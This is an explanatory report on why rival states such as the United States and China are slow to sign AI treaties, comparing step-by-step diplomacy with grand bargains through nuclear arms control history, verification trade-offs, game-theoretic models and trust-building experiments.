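# Sequenced diplomacy and grand bargains: why rival states are slow to sign AI treaties

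## What sequenced diplomacy and grand bargains are

Sequenced diplomacy and the grand bargain are two ways for rival states to limit a dangerous technology by agreement. In sequenced diplomacy, states negotiate a series of smaller agreements, each meant to make the next one possible. In a grand bargain, they settle many linked issues in one deal. Governments have used both approaches with nuclear weapons, and officials and researchers now argue over which would suit agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly between the United States and China.

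Rival powers have no binding agreement to limit AI, so any claim about how they would reach one is an inference from other technologies or from the early talks between the United States and China.

In this report, a grand bargain is a package in which each commitment depends on the others. Some writers use the term more loosely. After the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, a China Daily opinion piece applied it to an understanding that both countries would keep competing within limits they both recognize. That understanding describes a relationship but lists no obligations that anyone could check.

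Linking issues lets each side give up something it values less for something it values more. In one proposed AI trade, called "chips for safety," the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips, and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer (2026) rejects that trade in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, but it illustrates how linkage works. When issues are linked, a dispute over one holds up all the others. Negotiating in sequence avoids this problem, but either side can take the gains from the early steps and then stop.

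### The basic terms

Arms control is the practice of limiting the number, type, testing or use of weapons by agreement. It usually leaves both sides armed. A confidence-building measure is a smaller step, such as a hotline or advance notice, that reduces fear and surprise without limiting capability. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for instance, European states on both sides of the Cold War told each other about large military exercises beforehand so that nobody would mistake one for an invasion.

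Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. States do part of this remotely with their own satellites, sensors and other tools, which diplomats call national technical means. A satellite can count missile silos, but it cannot measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. That requires on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors check compliance in person.

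A binding agreement between states has legal force, unlike a political statement. For most major treaties, each state must ratify the treaty as well as sign it. Ratifying means formally consenting to be bound, usually after the state's legislature has approved. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The treaty enters into force, and its obligations begin to apply, once it meets a condition set in its text, such as a minimum number of ratifications. This can happen years after signature, and some treaties never enter into force.

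### Coverage, speed and legal force

Agreements between states differ in how much they cover, how fast states negotiate them, and whether they are legally binding, and these properties occur in many combinations. Debates about AI treaties often conflate the three, which makes it easy to picture a sequence as narrow, slow and voluntary, and a grand bargain as broad, sudden and legally binding.

A narrow deal can be reached quickly. In their *Joint Statement*, Ashton and Zarif (2013), the European Union's foreign policy chief and Iran's foreign minister, announced a six-month interim agreement on Iran's nuclear programme after a five-day meeting in Geneva, although earlier rounds of talks had prepared for it. A broad deal can also be carried out in stages. The comprehensive agreement that followed in 2015 had a timetable stretching over a decade and was not binding under international law.

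Speed can mean how soon negotiators agree on a deal or how soon it takes effect. They may finish a text quickly and then wait years for it to take effect, or bargain for years over measures that begin within weeks of agreement. Because AI changes so fast, the date that matters is when behaviour has to change.

### Why rivals race when both would rather not

The table shows the basic problem. Two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or advance a dangerous technology. A higher number means a better outcome for that state.

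| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A advances | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, worth 3 to each, to a race, worth 2 to each. But if B holds back, A gets 4 by advancing and 3 by holding back. If B advances, A gets 2 by advancing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by advancing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both advance and each gets 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

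A promise alone does not change these payoffs, but verification can. Suppose both states promise restraint, A cheats, and B has a probability *p* of finding out soon enough to advance as well. A then gets 2 if B catches it in time and 4 if B does not, for an average of 4 − 2*p*. Keeping the promise would give A 3, so A does better by cheating whenever *p* is below one half.

The answer depends heavily on how much an undetected lead is worth. If it were worth 10 instead of 4, the average gain from cheating would be 10 − 8*p*, and B would need a better than seven-in-eight chance of catching A in time. Arms controllers use the term "breakout" for a secret or sudden advance beyond agreed limits that is intended to gain a decisive lead. Governments that expect a lead in AI to be more decisive will want better verification before they sign.

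In these terms, a grand bargain raises the value of mutual restraint by adding other benefits, such as trade or sanctions relief. A sequence lowers the stakes of each step, so a state loses little if its rival cheats early. Neither method helps if a government prefers the race to mutual restraint, as it may if it expects to win or thinks the danger is exaggerated. In that case, the states have no shared interest in restraint for verification to protect.

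### Testing the definitions on Iran

The Iran nuclear talks are a useful test because they include an interim deal, a comprehensive deal and a collapse. The dispute was over uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same machines can enrich uranium to the level most power reactors need, about 5 percent or less, and to the roughly 90 percent typically used in weapons.

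The interim deal was the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) between Iran and the E3/EU+3, a group made up of China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. For six months, renewable by mutual consent, Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5 percent. It would dilute half of its uranium already enriched to 20 percent, keep the other half as oxide for reactor fuel, and halt further advances at its main nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, would get daily access to two enrichment plants. In return, the other parties would suspend some sanctions, such as those on petrochemicals and precious metals, and release an agreed amount of Iran's oil revenue held abroad.

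The preamble combines both approaches within two sentences. It describes the comprehensive solution as "a reciprocal, step-by-step process" and also as a whole in which "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed." A footnote mostly reconciles the two by applying the all-or-nothing rule to the final step and any steps in between, but not to the first. Iran and the six powers could therefore carry out the interim measures at once, while any concession on the final deal stayed provisional until the whole package was agreed.

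They hoped to conclude that package and begin carrying it out within a year, but negotiating it took nearly twenty months. In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges at its Natanz plant for ten years. For fifteen years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of that material. The IAEA would monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for twenty-five years. In return, the other parties agreed to lift United Nations, European and American nuclear sanctions. The agreement is 159 pages long with five annexes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Key Components of the JCPOA*.

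The deal with Iran was a grand bargain because it exchanged nuclear limits for sanctions relief in one package, but its steps came in sequence. The main sanctions relief came on "Implementation Day", once the IAEA had verified that Iran had taken the required nuclear steps. Further relief would follow eight years after the deal took effect, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The Security Council was to end its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue after ten years.

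The old United Nations sanctions could also be restored. If a complaint was still unresolved after about 35 days of dispute procedure, the Security Council had to vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief. The sanctions would return unless it passed a resolution to continue the relief within 30 more days, so a single permanent member could restore them with a veto. Each side could therefore take its next step knowing that it had a remedy if the other stopped.

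The Iran nuclear deal covered many issues, all of them nuclear. When President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, his *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Trump, 2018) began with Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, which the deal did not cover. In its statement on the withdrawal, the White House also criticized the nuclear terms, saying they at best delayed a weapon. How "grand" a bargain is depends on which issues the parties and their successors see as linked. A wider deal might have addressed the complaint about missiles and armed groups, but the parties might never have agreed to it.

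The Iran deal's legal form made it easier for the United States to leave. Weybrecht (2015), in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, reported a State Department letter describing the plan as "not a treaty or an executive agreement." The Security Council resolution that endorsed it was binding, but did not oblige Washington to lift its own sanctions. President Obama had waived those sanctions under existing law, and Weybrecht pointed out that a successor could reimpose them under the same law, which happened two and a half years later. *Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) counts the decision to avoid a treaty among the causes of the American exit. That is plausible, but the Senate might not have approved a treaty. Weybrecht thought Obama lacked the support in Congress to make the deal binding on future presidents, so the alternative may have been no deal.

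A second attempt at a sequence has stalled. An interim agreement gives governments a chance to reach the next one, but either can decline to take it. In June 2026, after a war that began that February, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum of understanding. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), the draft that officials read to reporters would have Iran at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two governments gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final agreement and missed the August 17 deadline. In November, Trump said the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, quoted in Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), asked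 Washington either to meet seven demands or to take confidence-building measures that would allow technical talks to start.

### A binding AI treaty that is not a bargain between rivals

One international AI treaty is written to be legally binding. In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. Parties must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention mostly does not cover rival states' main worries about each other. It sets no limit on what anyone may build, it excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights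 or democracy.

The Council of Europe's AI convention has not taken effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States but not China or Russia. Only the European Union, which is not a member state, had ratified it. Even a party that has ratified may leave on roughly three months' notice, so making a treaty binding makes leaving harder but does not prevent it.

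Several analysts want Washington and Beijing to pursue something smaller than a comprehensive treaty. Singer calls a grand bargain leading to a broad détente in AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable" and recommends talks confined to extreme risks, starting with how to test models for them. In *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, written after the two governments' first official AI talks in 2024, Lucero considers AI too broad a subject for any single treaty and proposes "multiple, targeted bargains." These are judgments about what the two governments would accept, and neither author had a past AI agreement to check them against.

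This preference for small steps usually rests on two claims. The first is that trust and verification take time to build, so rivals cannot safely bind themselves early. The Iran negotiators could rely on an agency with decades of experience in nuclear inspection, but AI has no equivalent. The second is that a binding deal made quickly would go out of date, because the technology it limits changes within months. The Council of Europe avoided this problem by writing general principles, which restrain states little but stay relevant longer than stricter numerical limits would.

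If both claims hold, they also pose a problem for the step-by-step approach, because the technology keeps advancing while the steps are under way. In *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing*, Lyons (2026) writes that technology moves "at the speed of compute" and diplomacy "at the speed of trust", and concludes that the two governments should start at once, with a cabinet-level meeting on military AI before the end of 2026.

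## Why proving compliance can block an agreement both sides want

A state that opens its bases and factories to foreign inspectors can prove that it is keeping an agreement, but it also shows a rival whatever else is there. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this transparency-security trade-off is the main reason rivals seldom limit their weapons, even when both would gain from doing so.

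### How the trade-off can rule out a deal

Coe and Vaynman start from the cost of arming. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2 percent of its output. States arm to strengthen their bargaining position in disputes, but two rivals could in principle negotiate the same outcome without spending the money.

When rival states fail to sign an arms agreement they both want, the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete. A government cannot easily prove peaceful intentions, but it can prove how many missiles it has by letting foreign inspectors count them. With enough access, inspectors would catch cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other. So something must stop states from granting that access.

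According to Coe and Vaynman, a deal has to meet a transparency requirement and a security requirement. The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of access, since inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that it is not worthwhile. This minimum rises if the forbidden weapon is more powerful or quicker to build. The security requirement sets a maximum, because the inspecting state must not learn so much that it would gain by breaking the deal and exploiting what it knows. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of access meets both requirements.

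In the earlier example of states A and B, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each state, a race was worth 2, and an undetected lead was worth 4, so B needed at least an even chance of catching A in time. Suppose B can detect cheating only by inspecting A, and that what its inspectors learn raises the value of a race to B from 2 to 2 + 1.5*p*, where *p* is the chance of catching A. When *p* is one half, B would get 2.75 from breaking the deal and 3 from keeping it, so the deal holds. If an undetected lead is worth 10 instead of 4, B needs *p* to be at least seven-eighths. With that much access, B would get about 3.3 from a race and would do better to break the deal. A can foresee this, so it refuses the inspections.

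States avoid the problem when national technical means and spies can do all the checking. Coe and Vaynman call a deal checked this way "closed" and one that relies on inspections or other cooperation "open". They show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states in their model would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This result assumes that enough access can make detection certain, which is reasonable for missiles but harder to accept for software.

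### How rare arms control is

Coe and Vaynman measure how rare arms control is by military spending rather than by the number of treaties. They study three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries: the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, the competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The trade-off arose in all three, but we cannot tell from this figure how much of the spending it caused.

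In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year, including some that victors imposed on defeated countries. Attempts to limit arming comprehensively are far rarer. Coe and Dalton (2023) find them only among the major powers between the world wars and between the superpowers early in the Cold War. The trade-off would help explain this pattern, because inspectors usually need to see more to verify a comprehensive limit than a narrow one.

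Iraq is the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases. By 1996 it had ended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, although it planned to restart them once sanctions were gone. It still obstructed inspectors. The places they most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service that had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him. The United States was trying to organize his overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance to inspections as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

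Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. Their conclusion assumes that Washington mainly wanted Iraq to disarm. If Washington wanted to remove Saddam regardless, even perfect inspections might not have prevented the war.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain refused to admit any, partly because they would have found its military stocks dangerously low. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A state hiding weakness can therefore have good reason to refuse inspections even if it has no plan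 to cheat.

### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the air or the ocean from outside each other's territory. They relied on vibrations in the ground to detect underground tests, but could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. American officials maintained that a country could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* (1963). Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle a doubtful case.

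The two governments bargained over how many visits to allow each year. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three and the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer the following year, saying that the West wanted to send in spies. After the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he would accept some inspections after all. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven, but Khrushchev would not go above three.

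The two sides may also have misunderstood each other. In April 1963, the State Department instructed the American ambassador in Moscow to say, if the question arose, that Washington had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). Khrushchev withdrew his offer entirely in July, according to the department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The treaty signed that summer did not cover underground tests, so it needed no inspections.

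Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both three and seven inspections a year as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. Suppose seismologists could not explain 100 tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Three visits would give them a 3 percent chance of checking any particular tremor, and seven visits a 7 percent chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they would still miss many. Whether seven visits would deter a cheat depends on how useful a small secret test would be and how much the cheat would suffer if caught, which seismologists cannot measure. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

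Moscow's main worry about inspections was espionage. A 1963 paper for the American arms control agency, cited in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, concluded that the Soviet military feared inspectors would help the United States find targets. In 1959, the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they posed no threat to its other military secrets. This suggests it objected to what inspectors might see on its own territory, not to inspection itself.

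But the trade-off is probably only part of the explanation. Both governments had accepted some inspections, and four more visits a year seem very unlikely to have made either one unsafe. They also disagreed about treaty language and how the inspections would work.

### Technology with both military and civilian uses

Inspection is harder when the technology covered by an agreement also has civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe rate weapons technologies on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors must see more when distinguishability is low,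 and they learn more about unrelated matters in the process when integration is high.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these scales to 24 technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases. The table shows how many of those cases produced an agreement.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | 2 of 2, including long-range missiles after 1970 | 3 of 6, including nuclear technology |
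| **Many uses** | 16 of 16, including warships and aircraft (3 imposed on defeated countries) | 1 of 5: biological weapons, without verification |

Nuclear technology shows why it matters how widely a technology is used. Enrichment can serve civilian or military purposes, so states needed intrusive inspections. They accepted these because inspectors can learn little from a nuclear plant about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. Where a technology was widely used and its military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, states faced what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. That category has only five cases, including motor vehicles, which states have shown little interest in banning. Vaynman and Volpe also assigned the ratings themselves.

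Satellites provide better evidence because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s satellites had few uses and American intelligence could tell what they were for, so the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s satellites had many more uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the American Space Shuttle to a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks on such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Worsening relations may have contributed, but the same governments signed an agreement on long-range missiles in June 1979 while the satellite talks were stalled.

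There are two competing explanations for the missile agreements of the 1970s. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missile numbers but could not agree on inspections, yet in 1972 they limited missile launchers without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the missiles had become easier to identify, because the Soviet Union had moved them into underground silos while civilian rockets still used large launch sites. For AI, the first explanation would be a reason to invest in better sensors, and the second a reason to limit something that is already easy to recognize.

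### Where AI falls on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe did not rate AI, but they predict that it will fall in the dead zone. The case is strong on distinguishability, because a military model can run on the same chips as a commercial one and come from the same kind of training, and its owner can switch it between uses almost instantly. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give the example of a model that writes a legal brief in the morning and fraudulent emails at noon, and conclude that inspections cannot work. AI is also highly integrated, since companies and armed forces use it for many unrelated tasks. An inspector who studied a model closely enough to learn its purpose could also learn a great deal about the organization that built it.

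This placement assumes that the agreement limits military AI. Governments could instead set a compute threshold, a rule that applies to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, whatever the model is for. Inspectors would then have to establish the size of a training run but not its purpose. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option from the 1930s, when the great powers could have limited mechanized armies by banning all motor vehicles, civilian and military. The ban would have been easier to check, but it would have ruined the civilian economy.

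A compute threshold would therefore make AI easier to monitor, though it would burden civilian developers if it restricted what they could train. Daley notes that data centres and their power supplies are visible from outside. Outside observers still can't see what the chips are doing, and a company can use the same chips to train a new model or to run an old one for its customers. A threshold also would not reduce integration, because the data centre would still hold other secrets. On this reading, AI under a compute threshold falls somewhere between warships and the dead zone.

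### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley examines a hypothetical AI agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold on chips covered by the agreement. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint technical office would compare selected records with lists of chips and could ask for access if something looked wrong. Both countries could continue to train larger models, but each would have warning of the other's large training runs.

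Daley draws three warnings from arms control, beginning with Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, and argues that in AI, solving one of these problems can worsen another. Suppose the joint office receives detailed logs of chip use. It might be able to prove how large a training run was, but it might also learn when a laboratory was preparing a new model or how efficient its methods were. The laboratory could remove those details, but the office would then find it harder to rule out that someone had split a large run into several small ones. With better AI analysis, the office might find the hidden run in the remaining data, but it might also recover the secrets the laboratory had removed. Any remaining doubt would give domestic opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access, which would again put the laboratory's secrets at risk.

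Talks could plausibly stall this way, though no government has tried such an agreement. The two sides might still settle once the remaining uncertainty was small enough for both, as negotiators nearly did over the number of test ban inspections. The agreement would also require less of each state than a limit on capability would. A state that failed to detect an undeclared run would lose some warning time, but it would not have held back its own research in the meantime.

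### Inspection tools that reveal only compliance

One reply is that engineers can build tools that reveal whether a state is complying and nothing else. The best precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the superpowers gave up a class of missiles. The Soviet Union made a banned missile, the SS-20, at the same plant as a permitted one, the SS-25, and their first stages were identical. Opening each canister as it left the plant would have exposed the design of the permitted missile.

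American engineers solved this with a radiation scanner at the factory gate. Coe and Vaynman write that it measured the second stage through the closed canister, which was enough to tell the two missiles apart. Suspicion remained, and Soviet officials later complained that the scanner recorded images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed. The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about inspections in general, deciding that the military was mostly hiding waste and disorganization and that foreigners would gain little advantage from seeing it.

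Daley mentions AI chips that could use cryptography to confirm how they had been used without disclosing the training process. If both governments trusted such chips, they could have more certainty without exposing more secrets, which would remove the main cause of Daley's cycle. But the missile scanner had to check only one fixed thing about an object that had to pass through a known gate, while an AI inspector would also need to know that no uncounted chips were running elsewhere. And each government would have to believe that the chips contained no hidden means of spying or deception, which would be difficult if its rival had designed them.

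An independent inspectorate could also receive the secrets and report only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would remove the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to believe that the inspectorate was impartial and that no intelligence service had infiltrated it, which Iraq had reason to doubt.

### The fear of being locked into second place

Even perfect verification would not help if one side disliked the limit itself. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in the appendix to their article that the 1964 missile freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. This gave Moscow a reason to refuse no matter how the two sides checked compliance. A country that is behind in AI could object to a freeze for the same reason. Vaynman and Volpe write that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the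 United States. Inspections could make the lagging country more fearful by showing the leader how far behind it was.

Dodge and Hochberg argue the reverse, that Beijing favours limits on AI because it is behind and would benefit if the United States slowed down, especially if China then cheated. Daley also expects that a country that is behind would welcome warning of its rival's training runs, while a leader that expects its advantage to last would refuse to give it. Both arguments about China rely on inferring its motives from its position and public conduct. They can both be right about different limits, because a freeze preserves the gap between the two countries, while a ceiling that only the leader has reached lets the other catch up.

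Governments that want to reveal as little as possible to inspectors have reason to favour a narrow agreement. But a government that offers only a narrow limit has little with which to compensate a rival that would be stuck in second place. It could offer trade concessions or access to technology as part of a larger bargain, but if that bargain also limited more activities, inspectors would have to see more.

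## Whether small steps build trust

A government that does not trust its rival can start by proposing a small agreement. If the rival keeps it, a larger agreement looks safer. Sequenced diplomacy relies on this reasoning, which holds only if an untrustworthy rival would have broken the small agreement.

### Osgood's arms race in reverse

The psychologist Charles Osgood gave the best-known version of the idea that small steps build trust in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), calling it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a conciliatory step without waiting for negotiations and invites the other to respond. Matthew Bunn explains the rules in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013). Each step should be small and reversible enough that it does not endanger the country taking it, but large and clear enough to convince the adversary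 that something has changed. If the adversary responds with a comparable step, the first country takes a bigger one. If not, the first country can reverse course with little harm.

Osgood proposed a strategy but did not prove that it would work. It assumes that much of the hostility comes from fear, with each side reading the other's defensive moves as threats. A rival with aggressive aims could accept the concessions and offer in return only what it did not need. Osgood's rules for a good step are also hard to satisfy together, because a step that is easy to reverse is usually easy to fake.

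### What a first step is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival is trustworthy. The government gains the amount at stake if the rival keeps a deal and loses the same amount if the rival breaks it. The table compares a single deal with a stake of 100 to a sequence of deals that starts with a stake of 10.

| | Rival is trustworthy (40%) | Rival is a cheat (60%) | Average |
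|---|---|---|---|
| Single deal at 100 | +100 | −100 | −20 |
| Deal at 10, then 100; a cheat breaks the first | +110 | −10 | +38 |
| Deal at 10, then 100; a cheat breaks the second | +110 | −90 | −10 |

The government should refuse the single deal. If a cheat would break a small first deal, it is well worth starting with one and offering a larger deal later, since the government loses only 10 to a cheat and never offers it the larger deal. But a patient cheat honours the small deal and breaks the large one. The government then gains 10 from the first step and, on average, loses 20 on the second. Because every kind of rival honours the small deal, the government learns nothing about which kind it faces and would do better to stop after the first step.

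Real cases will fall somewhere in between. With these numbers, the larger deal is worth signing only if the first step exposes more than a third of cheats, because otherwise a rival that passes is no more likely to be trustworthy than not. A step, however friendly it looks, is informative only if honouring it would harm a cheat's interests.

### Signals that a cheat would not send

Kydd (2000) used a mathematical model in *Overcoming Mistrust* to show how small cooperative gestures at the start can overcome mistrust within a group. In a related model, players who care only about themselves can also come to trust one another if they keep meeting.

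Kydd also built the standard model of how two states reassure each other with costly signals, meaning actions that a trustworthy state would take and an untrustworthy one would lose too much by imitating. In this model, a trustworthy state prefers to return cooperation, while an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit it. Neither state knows which kind the other is. Kydd proved that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will.

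This condition is hard to meet. In the earlier example of states A and B, a race was worth 2 to each state, mutual restraint 3, and an undetected lead 4. Winning a rival's trust is therefore worth an extra 1 to a state that will also show restraint, and an extra 2 to a state that will cheat. If a concession harms both kinds of state equally, a cheat will accept any loss that a trustworthy state will. The concession can distinguish them only if it harms the cheat much more. Giving up weapons designed for a surprise attack might do this, since a state with no plans to attack would lose little.

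Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model of reassurance in laboratory experiments. Their paper, *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, reports strong support for the direction of the effects the model predicts. They also note that there is little empirical work on how states reassure each other.

### How fast the stakes can rise

Even a well-chosen first step can fail if the next one is too large. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) modelled a long partnership in which neither partner knows whether the other will eventually cheat. The partners set the stakes together, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. Watson's later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, showed that two well-intentioned partners can reach lasting cooperation however pessimistic they are at first, as long as they can start small and let the stakes grow. Under the arrangements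 that are best for the partners, cheats also reveal themselves quickly.

A simpler game, in *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson 2022), shows why the stakes must grow slowly. Only one player is under suspicion. The other sets the stake in each round, and the suspect then cooperates or betrays. A betrayal ends the relationship. Suppose cooperating gives the suspect a payoff equal to the stake, betraying gives 20 times as much, and the suspect values a payoff in the next round at 90 percent of the same payoff now. Betraying at a stake of 10 is worth 200. Cooperating at that stake and then betraying in the next round at a stake of *S* is worth 10 + 18*S*, so the suspect does better by waiting if *S* is above about 10.6.

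A cheat in this example will therefore wait if the stake is about to rise by more than 6 percent. At the fastest pace that still makes the cheat betray at once, the stake would take 43 rounds to grow from 10 to 100. The pace could be quicker if the cheat were less patient. A government can raise the stakes faster than this, but it will learn less from each promise its rival keeps.

Exposing cheats quickly also depends on the partners committing to a slow schedule. Once the cheats have betrayed, the remaining partners would like to go straight to the full stake. But a cheat who expects this will behave well until then, so the partners must keep to the schedule even after it has exposed the cheats. If they can renegotiate, as in Watson's 1999 model, cheats are exposed more slowly. Governments would find this commitment hard to keep, since an election or a crisis can change what they want from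 an agreement.

Two assumptions in these models fit AI poorly. The first is that a player discovers a betrayal as soon as it happens, whereas a state might never notice a secret training run. The second is that the players control how much is at stake. In AI, the stakes may rise without anyone choosing this, because a promise about large training runs covers more powerful systems each year.

### What happened in the laboratory

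Economists have tested starting small with people playing for money. In *Building rational cooperation on their own* (2018), Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma twice. Each player had ten tokens divided between the two stages, and in each stage could either keep that stage's tokens or give the partner three times as many. They ran eight sessions of 22 people at the University of Wisconsin. In most sessions each person played 20 of these games, always with a new partner. A computer chose how to divide the tokens in five sessions, and the players chose in the other three.

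Pairs earned most when about a third of the tokens were at stake in the first stage and two-thirds in the second. Players gradually discovered this. In the 20-game sessions where they chose how to divide the tokens, the share favouring a smaller first stage rose from 36 percent in the first six games to 54 percent in the last six. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, explain that the first stage must not be too small, because cooperating when almost nothing is at stake reveals nothing about the partner.

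Over the last ten games, pairs also earned about 10 percent more when they set the stakes themselves than when the computer did. This was partly because they chose better divisions. But among pairs with fairly even divisions, those who chose their own still earned about 19 percent more than those who got similar ones from the computer. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that players learned something about their partners from the divisions those partners proposed. A government might likewise learn something about a rival from the first step it proposes.

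Another experiment took place at Renmin University in Beijing in 2010. Its 256 participants, mostly students, played a game in groups of four. In each round, every player had 20 points and could contribute either a fixed number of them or nothing. If all four contributed, each got back double what they had put in. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost the points they had put in. The table shows the three main versions of the game, each played by 18 groups.

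| Required contribution | Groups in which all four contributed in round 12 |
|---|---|
| 14 points from the start | 16.7% |
| 2 points for six rounds, then 14 | 33.3% |
| 2 points, rising by 2 each round to 12, then 14 | 61.1% |

About two-thirds of the groups that started at 2 points cooperated at first. Many stopped cooperating in the seventh round if the requirement jumped to 14, but most kept cooperating if it rose gradually. When the experimenters later mixed the players into new groups, those who had faced gradual increases were 12 percentage points more likely to contribute in the first round. The difference disappeared after that round, so the trust they had built did not last among strangers.

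Hua and Watson cite this experiment as evidence for starting small, but it left out the hardest part of arms control, because nobody in the Beijing game could profit by betraying a group that was otherwise cooperating. Players who held back did so out of caution, so the only problem was persuading everyone that the others would contribute. The result is encouraging if rival states want mutual restraint and fear only that the other side will back out from caution. But in the prisoner's dilemma between states A and B, each state can gain by cheating a partner that keeps its word.

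In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) examined whether starting small is worth the time it takes. In their experiment, 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz played as senders and receivers. In each round, a sender decided whether to trust a receiver, who could then repay the trust or take the money. Some senders could choose low, medium or high trust, while others could choose only high trust or none. Each pairing lasted four rounds on average. In every version, one receiver in eight was a computer that always repaid.

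In the basic version of the game, pairs achieved 33 percent of the possible joint gains when they could build trust gradually and 46 percent when they had to choose between full trust and none. In the riskiest version, three of the eight receivers were computers that always took the money, and senders earned less from trusting even when receivers repaid them. Pairs in that version achieved 13 percent of the possible gains when they could build trust gradually and 1 percent when they could not. Kartal and colleagues found no clear difference in overall gains in two intermediate versions.

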